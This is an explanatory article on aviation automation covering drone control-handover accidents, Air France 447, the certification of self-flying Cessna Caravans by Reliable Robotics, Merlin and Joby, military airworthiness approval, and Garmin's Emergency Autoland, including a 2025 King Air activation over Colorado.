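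The FAA's rule that only one station may control an aircraft at a time would not have prevented any of these accidents. Throughout the Nogales flight, only one console was in control at a time.

The next hazard is mode confusion, which Williams illustrates with the Hunter, another Army drone. A maintenance worker switched off its autopilot and forgot to turn it back on. The take-off pilot stood outside, watched the aircraft and steered it by hand, so he or she did not need the autopilot. The pilot then handed over to a colleague indoors, who steered by setting a heading, speed and altitude for the autopilot to follow. The colleague assumed the autopilot was working, did not notice the aircraft descending, and could not save it.

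The Nogales crew were mistaken about the stored route as well as the engine. The route was supposed to take the aircraft up to 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial altitude of 9,000 feet and nobody had changed it. Even with its engine running, the aircraft might well have descended after the crew cut the link.

Another hazard is that two controllers can give commands at once. Hobbs describes a "make before break" transfer, in which the receiving station connects before the other one disconnects. For a short time both pilots can command the aircraft, so they have to coordinate carefully. The co-pilots of Air France 447 did not coordinate. One took priority over the controls without announcing it, and the other silently took it back almost immediately. Two minutes later both were moving their sidesticks at once.

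The opposite arrangement is "break before you make", in which the first station disconnects before the second connects. Nobody is in control during the gap, which can last several seconds or longer, and neither pilot can talk to air traffic control through the aircraft's radio. The FAA said in 2013 that it would not accept this method for future operations in civil airspace. The Altair's change of consoles took so long that the aircraft began its lost-link procedure. A seamless transfer avoids both the overlap and the gap, but the levers can still be mismatched.

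A switch can also come too late, or when nobody wants it. The unwanted autopilot disconnection on Air France 447 came at a height where the aircraft had little margin for error. Drones have a milder version of the problem. Most radio interruptions are short, so an onboard timer delays the start of the lost-link procedure. One pilot told Hobbs and his colleagues about an aircraft that kept turning for home when the link dropped and turning back when it returned, which used up fuel. The pilot set the timer to just under the length of the mission. That stopped the unwanted switches, but after a real failure the aircraft would have carried on for hours before starting the procedure.

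The last hazard is that the person receiving control may have lost track of the situation or never understood it. The captain of Air France 447 returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling rapidly but still close to its cruising altitude. The BEA thought it was very difficult for him to work out what was wrong because he had missed the events leading up to it. He would have needed to question the co-pilots, but he didn't have time.

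Williams found that in most of the transfer accidents he reviewed, the receiving crew did not know how the system was set, sometimes because they had skipped a checklist and sometimes because the displays did not show them what they needed. A new crew in an airliner can watch for a while before taking over, but a relief crew for a drone may not have been in the room during the flight.

### What research says about watching automation

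Williams, a researcher at the FAA, compared accidents across several types of unmanned aircraft and found problems with transferring control in almost every type. His review shows that the problem was widespread, but it cannot give the risk per handover because nobody had counted the handovers that went well. According to earlier work cited by Hobbs, a long flight may involve many transfers, each adding to the total risk.

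Some of the clearest figures on controls whose effect changes come from drones steered by a pilot standing beside the runway, who has to reverse left and right when the aircraft turns to fly towards them. In the studies Williams cites, 68% of the human-factors accidents to one such drone, the Pioneer, involved the outside pilot's difficulties in landing it. For the Hunter, 47% happened during landing, and another 20% were due to the outside pilot's errors at take-off. Landing is difficult in any aircraft, so the reversal cannot explain all of these accidents. Still, the figures suggest that using the same lever to control a camera at some times and an engine at others is a poor idea.

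Automation also causes what Williams calls the "out-of-the-loop" syndrome, in which people who work alongside it become worse at noticing its errors and at doing the task by hand. Drivers have a similar problem when they have to take over from an automated car. One remedy is to show the pilot more of what the aircraft is about to do, but this helps only if the pilot can also intervene, which the controls on some aircraft don't allow. The pilot of Helios, a solar-powered drone that broke up in turbulence in 2003, could give instructions to the autopilot through a control panel but had no direct way of steadying the aircraft. In the ten minutes before the accident, the pilot was also busy with an upcoming handover.

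Unlike pilots on board, remote pilots cannot hear the engine or feel the aircraft level off. At Nogales, a pilot on board would presumably have noticed the engine stopping without needing a display. When Hobbs and his colleagues asked remote pilots in focus groups to recall hazardous events, one described a stuck throttle that went unnoticed until the aircraft was 300 feet above the altitude it was meant to hold. Delay on the control link makes this worse. A command sent through a nearby antenna takes about a tenth of a second to reach the aircraft, but over a satellite the pilot may wait a second or more to see the result.

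Watching a screen for hours is also dull. Hobbs cites a 2006 study that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among US Air Force Predator pilots and identified the control station as a major contributor. Banning visitors and removing windows would reduce distraction but could make the boredom worse.

Accident rates are consistent with this but don't prove it. In 2015 the US Air Force lost 4.0 of its MQ-9s, the military name for the Predator B, per 100,000 flying hours, against 0.41 for its manned aircraft. Hobbs mentions uncertified parts and a lack of backup systems as causes of the gap, along with poor attention to human factors. The figures don't show how many of the losses involved a handover.

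### Training or design?

Both crashes can be read as failures of training. The Nogales pilot had missed the lessons on handovers and did not use the checklist, while the Altair's pilot used a checklist to restart the engine after the same mistake. The NTSB's probable cause supports this reading, since both parts concern what people failed to do. The board also judged the Nogales pilot not proficient in emergency procedures.

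Yet the first recommendation in the NTSB's letter to CBP was to change the machine. The board found that giving one lever two functions could lead to an unintended engine shutdown if someone failed to follow the procedure. The Altair incident is good evidence for this, because it meant that two crews had stopped an engine in the same way within 21 months, and the second aircraft still had nothing to prevent it.

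In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues classify the accident as mode confusion. They argue that it could have been prevented by a warning and a lockout that blocked the transfer while the levers did not match. To those who would prefer more training, they reply that engineers should design for operators who may make mistakes. It is hard to disagree, since the pilot easily missed even the little that the checklist required.

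Carrigan and colleagues also criticise the NTSB for focusing on the immediate causes and overlooking organisational ones, such as the lack of a proper reliability analysis. This is only partly fair, because the NTSB objected in its letter to CBP that CBP had never required General Atomics to carry out a comprehensive safety assessment of the system, and that CBP's staff lacked the engineering knowledge to check the contractor's maintenance.

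A lockout was among the changes proposed after the crash. The NTSB could not say whether it worked, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Crews change consoles mostly when one has failed, so a lockout that relied on lever positions from a frozen console might block the handover when the crew needed it. In a report dated April 2006, the month of the crash, Williams had suggested another solution, which was to link the two stations so that the receiving one automatically took on the other's settings. With physical levers, that would require motors to move them, or software that kept the old setting until the pilot had moved the lever to match.

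After the Air France 447 crash, the airline and the pilots' unions argued with Airbus over who was to blame, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. The BEA called for changes to both training and cockpit design. It found that the co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in a simulator, when they knew it was coming. Neither had learned to fly by hand at high altitude, where the margin before a stall is much smaller.

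But the BEA also doubted how much training could achieve. It attributed the pilot's excessive control movements partly to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", quoted in FlightGlobal's *David Learmount discusses the AF447 crash*. A simulator session cannot easily reproduce that shock, because trainees more or less know which failures to expect. Nor can it reproduce every combination of warnings that a loss of airspeed data may set off. In earlier incidents of this kind that the BEA studied, crews often said they had doubted the stall warning, so the reaction was not unique to the co-pilots of Air France 447.

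The demonstration flights that regulators watch have the same limitation. A test crew can show that the equipment works by changing control at an agreed time, with the levers matched and both pilots alert. To learn whether the handover is safe, they would have to try it with a lever in the wrong place or a pilot who is not expecting it, preferably in a simulator first.

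## Cargo planes and military helicopters on the way to flying without a pilot

Three American companies are converting the Cessna 208 Caravan to fly itself. The Caravan is a single-engined turboprop that often carries parcels between large and small airports. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies has civil approval to sell its system. One of them, Reliable Robotics, expects its first approval to keep a pilot in the cockpit. The US military, by contrast, flew a Black Hawk helicopter with nobody aboard in February 2022.

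Much of this gap comes from how the two sides approve aircraft. A civil regulator has to find that a design meets fixed rules before customers can fly it over towns every day. An armed service approves aircraft for its own missions, and its officials may decide that a mission justifies a risk the civil rules would not allow.

### What Reliable Robotics has agreed with the FAA

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company founded in 2017, wants a supplemental type certificate for a system that keeps the autopilot on for the whole flight, including taxi, take-off, landing and braking. In 2022 the company announced that the FAA had accepted the certification basis for this system in a signed "G-1 issue paper". The FAA uses issue papers to track difficult technical and regulatory questions until it settles them. The G-1 lists the airworthiness and environmental requirements that the modified aircraft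 must meet, but does not establish whether the aircraft will meet them.

The next agreement was a broader certification plan. According to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*, it brings together the certification basis, the means of showing compliance, the documents that Reliable must deliver and the issue papers. Reliable submitted its first draft more than four years before the FAA approved the plan. Robert Rose, the chief executive, said the company should get its certificate if it does everything in the plan, but the FAA still has to review all the test evidence. Reliable must test the aircraft in flight and in a simulator, show that the simulator is accurate, and validate each piece of hardware separately.

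In this first version, a licensed pilot sits in the cockpit and programs the flight but does not touch the flight controls. According to the 2022 announcement, the pilot's remaining job is "abnormal procedures". Reliable intends to apply later for a second approval, which would add better equipment for avoiding other aircraft and coping with a lost radio link. The pilot could then move to a control centre on the ground.

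The order makes sense because a pilot on board does several jobs that the first version doesn't automate. One is looking out for other aircraft. NASA, which has tested collision-avoidance technology with Reliable, says routine remote flying will need a combination of technologies to do this. Another job is deciding what to do when something breaks. In *Flying without a pilot*, published by the aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, Rose says automation can keep the wings level and hold the best gliding speed after an engine failure, but a person is better at quickly choosing where to land.

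Under Rose's division of labour, the pilot would choose a landing place without suddenly having to fly by hand, which would avoid one of the problems in the Air France 447 crash. But if some abnormal procedures require hand-flying, the pilot would face the hardest flying of the job after months of hardly touching the controls. The FAA would then need to see how ordinary Caravan pilots manage that takeover, as well as how reliably the autopilot works.

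Reliable's timetable has slipped. When the FAA approved the plan, Rose expected the certificate in 18 to 24 months. In October 2026, Rose again expected it in 18 to 24 months, which would mean between April and October 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*). Rose expects the move to a ground pilot to be at least three years away, and certification of the company's own collision-avoidance radar by the end of 2027. These are all the company's estimates, and the FAA has not committed to any of them.

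### Twelve minutes at Hollister

On 21 November 2023 a Caravan with Reliable's system taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed at Hollister, California, with nobody aboard. Aviation Week reported that the flight lasted about 12 minutes, including taxiing. A remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, supervised it from Reliable's headquarters 50 miles away, and observers on the ground watched the sky around the aircraft. Reliable said four FAA safety inspectors were also there, which shows the FAA's interest in the flight but isn't a finding about the system.

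According to AOPA's *Reliable Robotics achieves uncrewed flight*, Reliable prepared for the flight with dozens of test flights and what Rose described as millions of hours of simulation. The company also put Tommalieh through hundreds of simulated flights in which engineers introduced failures and measured the response. Hollister had grown since Reliable flew a smaller Cessna there in 2019, so the FAA questioned the company about the risk to people living near the airport.

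Tommalieh had no control column or pedals. The remote pilot picks commands from a menu, for example to fly another circuit if there is an aircraft on the runway, and the software flies the aircraft. The pilot's voice goes by satellite to the aircraft's own radio, so controllers and other pilots hear it as if it came from the cockpit. The design has no levers, so it avoids the kind of mismatch that caused the Nogales crash. But a remote pilot who notices the aircraft drifting off the runway can only respond by choosing from the menu.

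Tommalieh had designed the interface and worked on the safety analysis, and so was an unusually good choice of pilot and a sensible one for a first flight. But we can learn little from that flight about how a newly hired pilot would cope with the same screen in difficult conditions at night, and it went so smoothly that even Tommalieh didn't need the backup measures.

### The Albuquerque flights

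Reliable held its next public demonstrations at Albuquerque International Sunport, a much busier airport that handles both airliners and military aircraft. Ryan (2026), in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, reports that a remotely piloted Caravan flew there in mid-October 2026 and that more test flights would follow before the end of the year.

The FAA announced the flight but did not say whether a safety pilot was aboard. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), an article on an investment site, reports that a safety pilot was in the cabin and a second pilot was in California. But it dates the flight to 21 October, a day after Ryan's report came out, so it may describe a different flight or have the date wrong. A safety pilot was probably aboard, but the public record doesn't confirm it, so outsiders can't tell whether the flight tested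 the aircraft without its most important backup.

The flights belong to a federal programme for new kinds of aircraft, and Albuquerque is one of its eight projects. Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, describes the programme as a three-year effort to collect data the FAA can use to write standards. Companies in the programme may also run some commercial services before certifying their aircraft. In Albuquerque International Sunport's *Reliable Robotics, City of Albuquerque Aviation Department Partner to Enhance Aviation Safety* (2026), the partners say that Reliable's own cargo airline will fly from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

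So Reliable may carry cargo on automated flights before the FAA has decided whether the system meets the requirements in the G-1 paper. Regulators have good reason to allow this because they need data from real airports to write sensible rules. But even if a cargo service under the programme looks like an ordinary airline service, it is not evidence that the FAA has found the system safe enough for general use.

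### Merlin and the staged software review

Merlin, a company in Boston, is seeking certification from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority first. The FAA takes part in the review under an agreement between New Zealand and the United States, so that it can later decide whether to accept the result. *Civil & Military Certification Programs* (Trank, 2024), a set of slides by Merlin's senior certification manager, describes the civil system as an autopilot that works from take-off to touchdown and a communication system that talks to air traffic control. Motors move the Caravan's existing controls, including the power lever, and sensors check that the flaps and trim are set correctly for take-off.

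Regulators normally review aircraft software in four "stages of involvement", because testing a finished program can't show that its developers worked carefully. In stage 1 they read the plans for writing and testing the software. In stage 2 they look at how the developers turned the requirements into a design and code. In stage 3 they review the testing, and in stage 4 they check that everything is complete and that the finished software is the version the evidence describes.

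AVweb's *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* reports that Merlin completed stage 1 in 2023 and announced stage 2 for its flight-control computer in October 2025. On 6 August 2026, the company announced stage 3 for that computer and for the communication system. For stage 3, the reviewers examined whether Merlin had tested the software against the requirements set earlier in the process.

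Suppose the software must set 5,000 feet as its target altitude when a controller clears the aircraft to 5,000 feet. In stage 3, the reviewers want to see a test of that requirement and a record of the result. They are not mainly looking for missing requirements, so if no requirement covers a controller who changes the altitude mid-sentence, the software could pass all its tests and still make the aircraft climb to the wrong altitude.

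Stage 3 also covers only two components. It doesn't cover the motors, the sensors, how all the parts work together in the air, or whether a pilot would understand what the system is doing. Merlin must address those elsewhere in the certification, and the two reviewed components still have to go through the final stage.

The communication system is the more unusual of the two because it uses machine learning to understand speech. It can turn a spoken instruction about heading, height or speed into a command for the flight-control computer, so if it mishears a number, the aircraft could follow the wrong instruction. Engineers can trace each requirement for ordinary software to the lines of code that carry it out, but they can't do this for a speech model because it has learned from examples and has no particular line of code for the word "five".

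Merlin says it has closed the issue paper on this technology and agreed with the New Zealand authority on what evidence the regulators will require. This is progress, because an applicant can't plan its tests without knowing the standard, but it doesn't mean the authority has found the speech model safe. Merlin announced the agreement at the same time as stage 3, so the stage 3 review of the communication system presumably dealt mostly with the conventional software around the model.

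The account of both steps comes from Merlin. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* reports that Merlin also wants to automate large freighters, which come under different rules from the Caravan. Merlin has not explained how its Caravan tests would count towards their approval, or given a date for its first supplemental type certificate. In the 2024 slides, Trank had planned for one by the end of 2025.

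*Merlin Gains New Zealand Design Authority* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's regulator now lets Merlin approve certain changes to aircraft designs itself. Civil regulators often delegate work in this way, and the regulator did not approve the autonomous system by doing so.

### Joby's flight across the United States

Joby Aviation, better known for its electric air taxi, bought its Caravan technology from Xwing in 2024. In September 2026, one of its Caravans flew 3,199 miles from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, with stops at Phoenix, Fort Worth and an Air Force base in South Carolina. Joby said that the aircraft handled the taxiing, take-offs, navigation and landings, and that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs (Ryan, 2026, *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*). People on the ground supervised it from as far as 2,323 miles away.

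According to Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), a remote pilot supervises each flight, updates the flight plan and talks to air traffic control. So a person may well have chosen the new route when the Caravan changed course to avoid thunderstorms. By EASA's definitions, the aircraft would be closer to automatic than autonomous.

Joby also names the remote pilot as pilot in command and says that a "monitoring pilot" is on board for some operations. This conflicts with the FAA's rules for optionally piloted aircraft, which keep the pilot in command on board. It is unclear from the company's announcement whether Joby flies under a different permission or the roles change when a monitoring pilot is aboard. After an accident on such a flight, an investigator would first want to know which pilot had the final say.

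A trip without inputs from the safety pilot shows that the system can complete a long journey through real weather and air traffic, which a few circuits of a quiet airfield can't show. It also shows that the safety pilot never thought it necessary to take over. But the safety pilot may still have been protecting the flight by watching for other aircraft, ready to warn the remote pilot about them.

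One trip also provides little evidence about rare failures. If dangerous failures happen at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/*n*. At a Caravan's usual speed, the journey would have taken about 16 hours in the air. On its own, a flight of that length without a dangerous failure gives 95% confidence only that the average rate is below about one every five hours.

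Joby says its system has flown more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours. Even if a safety pilot had never needed to step in, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 375 dangerous failures per 100,000 hours. The US Air Force's loss rate for its MQ-9 drones in 2015 was 4.0 per 100,000 hours. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than that, Joby would need about 75,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The comparison is a little harsh, because not every failure that needs a pilot would destroy an aircraft. It still shows why companies can't justify removing the pilot by counting demonstration flights, and why regulators ask for design analysis and tests with deliberate failures.

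The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* gives a similar account of an earlier campaign, in which Joby's Caravan flew daily between the Hawaiian islands under the control of a station in Guam. A safety pilot was on every flight but did not need to make manual inputs. This account supports Joby's claims better than another company announcement would, though the Air Force is a potential customer and was not assessing the aircraft for civil use.

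### How the armed services approve aircraft

The FAA does not decide whether a military aircraft may fly military missions. The services have their own engineers and officials for that. Trank has worked on both kinds of approval, and the slides compare them from an applicant's point of view:

| | FAA | US Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Design and operating rules in federal law | A handbook of criteria that engineers tailor to the aircraft and mission |
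| Use in view | A wide range of flights in public airspace | A particular military use |
| Where a design falls short | Little flexibility, usually with added limitations | Officials may accept the risk |
| Who checks the evidence | Mostly industry experts to whom the FAA delegates the work | The service's own experts |

Civil and Air Force certification differ most in how they treat a design that doesn't meet a requirement. A civil applicant has to comply or find an equally safe alternative. An Air Force official can judge how likely the shortfall is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, and approve the aircraft anyway. The official can also limit the risk by restricting where the aircraft flies or who may be near it.

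For experimental technology, the Air Force can go further and use a non-standard airworthiness assessment, which needs no certification basis. The applicant lists the hazards and the parts of the handbook that apply. Air Force reviewers first decide whether this approach is acceptable for the project, then check the design, precautions, restrictions and supporting data. If they are satisfied, the airworthiness authority issues a special flight release. Merlin is using this route to demonstrate its system on the KC-135, a large refuelling aircraft, and Trank reports that the Air Force approved the demonstration plan in October 2024.

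Like an FAA experimental certificate, this release relies on restrictions to make up for missing proof, but a military approval can lead directly to operational missions.

Military approval can be slow. Merlin planned to demonstrate its system in flight on the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, in the third quarter of 2025, but AIN reports that the design didn't pass its critical review until June 2026. Tailoring the rules saves some paperwork, but engineers still have to make the software work on the aircraft.

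A service that approves its own aircraft also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the mission to go ahead. Customs and Border Protection was in a similar position before the Nogales crash. The comparison is limited, since the Air Force has far more expertise and keeps technical approval separate from the people flying the mission. But the military can still decide that a risk is worth taking without anyone outside it having to agree.

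Reliable has sought both military and civil approval for its Caravan. Some time after the Hollister flight, it received a military airworthiness approval that covers both flight tests and operational missions for the Air Force, according to Daleo in *Reliable Robotics Earns Military Airworthiness for Remotely Piloted Caravan*. The Air Force later agreed to buy the system and test it on an uncrewed Caravan from mid-2026, according to Goldstein in *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force*. The company is still waiting for a civil certificate, which would keep a pilot aboard the same type of aircraft.

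The two authorities don't necessarily disagree about the aircraft, because the Air Force answered a narrower question than the FAA must. The Air Force can choose the bases, routes and cargo, and can stop the flights if it dislikes what it sees. Once the FAA grants a supplemental type certificate, Reliable can license the system to other Caravan operators, as it plans to do, and they will fly it over people who never agreed to take part in a test. A military approval can therefore give the FAA useful test data, but it can't replace the civil finding.

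### The K-MAX and the Black Hawk

In late 2011, almost 12 years before Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody aboard, US Marines began using a pilotless cargo helicopter to supply outposts in Afghanistan. The helicopter was the K-MAX, a single-seat civil model that Kaman built to carry heavy loads on a sling. Kaman and Lockheed Martin had converted it to fly with or without a pilot. The supplies would often otherwise have gone by lorry convoy on roads with hidden bombs. Losing a helicopter with nobody in it was better than losing a crew or the people in a convoy, so the Marines could reasonably accept a risk that the FAA would have refused over an American town.

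One of the helicopters crashed in June 2013 while delivering a load on its programmed route. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found that it had met a tailwind where its operators expected a headwind. It began to swing, the load underneath swung too, and the operators did not regain control in time. The investigators concluded that the crew could have prevented the crash by planning with newer weather reports and stepping in sooner.

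The K-MAX has bulging side windows so its pilot can lean over and watch the load. A pilot on board would have seen and felt the swing begin, and could have dropped the load or flown away. The ground crew had to recognise the problem from a distance and decide to interrupt a program that had worked on many earlier deliveries. Years of safe flying with a pilot could not have shown how well a ground crew would do this.

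Sikorsky, a helicopter manufacturer owned by Lockheed Martin, developed the automation for its optionally piloted Black Hawk with DARPA, the US military's research agency. A cockpit switch lets the helicopter fly with two pilots, with one pilot and software doing the work of a co-pilot, or with no pilot. On 5 February 2022, it flew for about half an hour over Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard. The US Army received an optionally piloted Black Hawk in March 2026.

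The switch is convenient for a commander who has too few pilots or a very dangerous delivery to make, but someone can set it to the wrong number of pilots. If it is set to two and only one is aboard, that pilot and the software may each leave a task to the missing pilot. The FAA guards against a similar mistake in an OPA/UAS by requiring an inspection and a written record each time someone converts the aircraft. The Army does not have to follow that rule, so it needs its own way to check that the setting matches the crew.

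The delivery in March 2026 doesn't mean the Army has approved routine flights with no crew. A service can accept an aircraft for testing, allow pilotless cargo flights later, and decide separately whether soldiers may ride in the back. That last decision would be much harder, because passengers would face the risk that removing the pilots was meant to avoid.

### Does flying with a pilot count as evidence?

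Reliable's plan depends on the first certificate making the second one easier. One of its investors, quoted by Nexithon Technologies, expects the first approval to serve as a model for the whole industry. The plan has some merit, because the FAA will already have examined the computers, the motors and the simulator, so the company won't have to start again when it asks to move the pilot to the ground.

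The plan could also produce the flying hours that demonstrations can't. Reliable's airline flies six Caravans, six days a week. If each flew three hours a day with the system on, they would take more than 13 years to reach 75,000 hours. The company says it has commitments for more than 200 systems, though these are not firm orders. A fleet of 200 on the same schedule would reach 75,000 hours in about five months. Regulators are unlikely to let 200 unproven aircraft fly without pilots to collect the same data, so flying with pilots aboard may be the only practical way to get it.

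How much of the experience from flights with a pilot aboard would count toward flying without one depends on what it measures. A motor that moves the elevator wears the same way whether or not a pilot is aboard, so its hours count almost in full. So do ordinary landings, if the pilot didn't help. Even the failures are useful, because they show how often an aircraft meets a situation the software can't handle. A company that wants to fly without a pilot needs to know that rate, which it can only guess at before these flights.

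The experience counts for much less in those situations. If the pilot deals with every abnormal event, a million safe hours may show only that the pilot and the software are safe together. The functions that Reliable plans to add for the second approval, such as its response to a lost link, will have no record from the first if they weren't on the aircraft then. A later software version may also behave differently in ways that weaken the older evidence.

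To learn more from these flights, the operator could record every action by the pilot, including warnings and radio calls, and engineers could replay each event in a simulator without the pilot's help. Some replays would end in a crash, while others would show that the pilot stepped in too early and the software would have recovered. Counting interventions alone could therefore make the system look either better or worse than it is. The replays are only as accurate as the simulator, which is one reason the FAA wants Reliable to validate it.

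New equipment can also run in the background while the pilot stays responsible. In the NASA test, Reliable's remote pilot received data from a ground radar that tracked nearby aircraft, while a safety pilot on board could still look out of the window. Researchers can compare the radar's detections with the actual traffic, and if the radar misses an aircraft, they can record the error while the safety pilot can still avoid a collision. A few thousand hours of this would be better evidence for removing the pilot than many more hours in which the pilot watched for traffic and nobody recorded what the pilot saw.

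Even then, the operator would have to test some things with the cockpit empty or in a close simulation of that. Ground crews behave differently when they know that nobody on board can rescue the aircraft, and a remote pilot may have to handle a failure with a delayed picture and no feeling of movement. The 12-minute flight at Hollister was too short to measure any of this. A cautious regulator could ask for many more such flights over unpopulated land, with deliberate failures and remote pilots who did not design the system, before it let the Caravan fly over a town with nobody on board.

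## Emergency systems that take control from the pilot

Regulators have approved software that can take over an aeroplane and land it without help from anyone on board, but only for when the pilot cannot fly. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells it as Emergency Autoland. The FAA certified the first aircraft with it in May 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). Autoland transfers control from human to machine, whereas on Air France 447 the autopilot handed control to pilots who weren't ready for it. Autoland can also start the handover itself.

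### How Emergency Autoland works

The trade publication The Air Current calls a 1999 crash the direct inspiration for Autoland. On 25 October that year, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, and its pilots stopped answering the radio. Nearly four hours later the plane crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) also lists three automatic triggers: a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight that the autopilot has had to level out for some time, and a long period without pilot action. After a pressure loss, an Emergency Descent Mode starts first. By default, it turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet. If nobody has cancelled it by then, Autoland starts.

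When someone presses the button, the pilot has up to ten seconds to cancel before the software begins to fly, or two minutes if the system started automatically. The pilot can also cancel at any time after that with the red autopilot disconnect button on the control yoke or the autopilot's own switch.

Once active, the system sets the transponder to the emergency code and transmits a Mayday call in a synthetic voice. It then normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this delay gives air traffic controllers time to move other aircraft out of the way.

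The software looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the aircraft's remaining range if that is shorter. It ranks airports by weather, wind, runway length and whether they have a control tower. An airport must have a published approach that an aircraft can fly by satellite navigation. The software is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. The synthetic voice then broadcasts the aircraft's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", its position, the chosen runway and the minutes left until landing. Within 12 nautical miles of the airport, the system switches to the tower's frequency and repeats the message every 90 seconds.

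If the aircraft arrives too high, it circles down before starting its approach. The system lowers the flaps and landing gear, and uses a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, to time when it raises the nose just before touchdown. After landing, it brakes to a stop on the centre line and, in some aircraft, shuts down the engines, leaving someone else to clear the runway.

Autoland cannot detect other aircraft and doesn't follow controllers' instructions. It will not break off a landing if a lorry is on the runway, and older versions of the software cannot read notices that a runway has closed. If the satellite signal fails, the aircraft flies straight on until the signal returns. People on the ground therefore have to keep everyone else out of the aircraft's way, which is reasonable if nobody on board can fly.

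### An approval that assumed the worst

Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, described the situation Autoland is designed for as "post-catastrophic". If the only people who can fly the aircraft are unconscious, it will almost certainly crash, so even an imperfect system is a great improvement. Garmin used this argument to ask for a lower reliability requirement than the one for airliners' automatic landing systems, and the FAA and EASA generally agreed.

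Airliner systems have two or three copies of the autopilot, radio altimeter and navigation equipment, and can land only at airports with suitable ground equipment. The target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event in a billion flight hours. Straub told The Air Current that this standard would have put Autoland out of reach of many owners of small aircraft. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has disclosed which requirements they relaxed, so outsiders cannot tell how much less reliable Autoland may be than airliner systems.

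Autoland helps when an aircraft is less likely to crash with it than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that Autoland would crash one in 100 of the aircraft it takes over. If the pilots were unconscious, almost all of those aircraft would crash without it, so Autoland would save about 99 in 100. But if alert pilots facing the same emergency would crash only one in 1,000, letting Autoland fly would cause ten times as many crashes. The FAA had to be satisfied that Autoland was safer than having no pilot, which is much easier to show than that it is safer than a good pilot.

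The approval therefore depends heavily on an operating limitation. FAA-approved wording in the King Air's flight manual supplement limits the system's use to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA told The Air Current that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use it. When the first approval came in 2020, a Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine automatic landings "would be much tougher" to certify.

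Garmin expected the main user to be a frightened passenger, so it designed a touchscreen that lets passengers talk to air traffic controllers while keeping their hands away from the flight controls and the disconnect button. It spent less time on what a conscious pilot might want to do.

### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025 a King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop, left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The owner had added Autoland to the 1984 aircraft that February, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure, and both pilots put on their oxygen masks. The Emergency Descent Mode and then Autoland engaged automatically, and the software selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, for the landing.

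The pilots were conscious and could have cancelled Autoland with one button, but they left it on. Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave the reasons in a statement quoted in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*. They were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. He also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's system, which meant the pilots could not keep the parts they wanted and switch off the rest.

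Meanwhile the synthetic voice kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation". A nearby pilot heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently talking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure and then fall silent. The King Air's crew could transmit only on that frequency, because they would have had to cancel Autoland to select another. The tower controller mistakenly told another pilot that the King Air had no radio. The controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway "if you can hear me" and closed the airport to other traffic. It landed safely at around 2:20 p.m. and flew on to Oklahoma City the next day.

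The broadcast was wrong because the software does not measure a pilot's condition. It treats a lack of response as incapacity, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to leave the system alone from one who has passed out. Mode confusion usually affects the person at the controls, but here the crew knew what was flying the aircraft and the people on the ground were misled. The Civil Aviation Authority tells British controllers to assume a medical emergency on board whenever Autoland activates, and anyone following that advice would have been misled too.

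The false message probably did little harm that day, since an aircraft without cabin pressure needed a clear runway anyway, but it could matter more on another flight. Autoland cannot break off a landing, so if a vehicle had blocked the runway, only the pilots could have avoided it, by cancelling Autoland close to the ground and climbing away by hand. A controller who thinks the pilots are unconscious has less reason to warn them. The flight manual supplement doesn't mention this limitation, so the pilots might have been waiting for Autoland to break off the landing.

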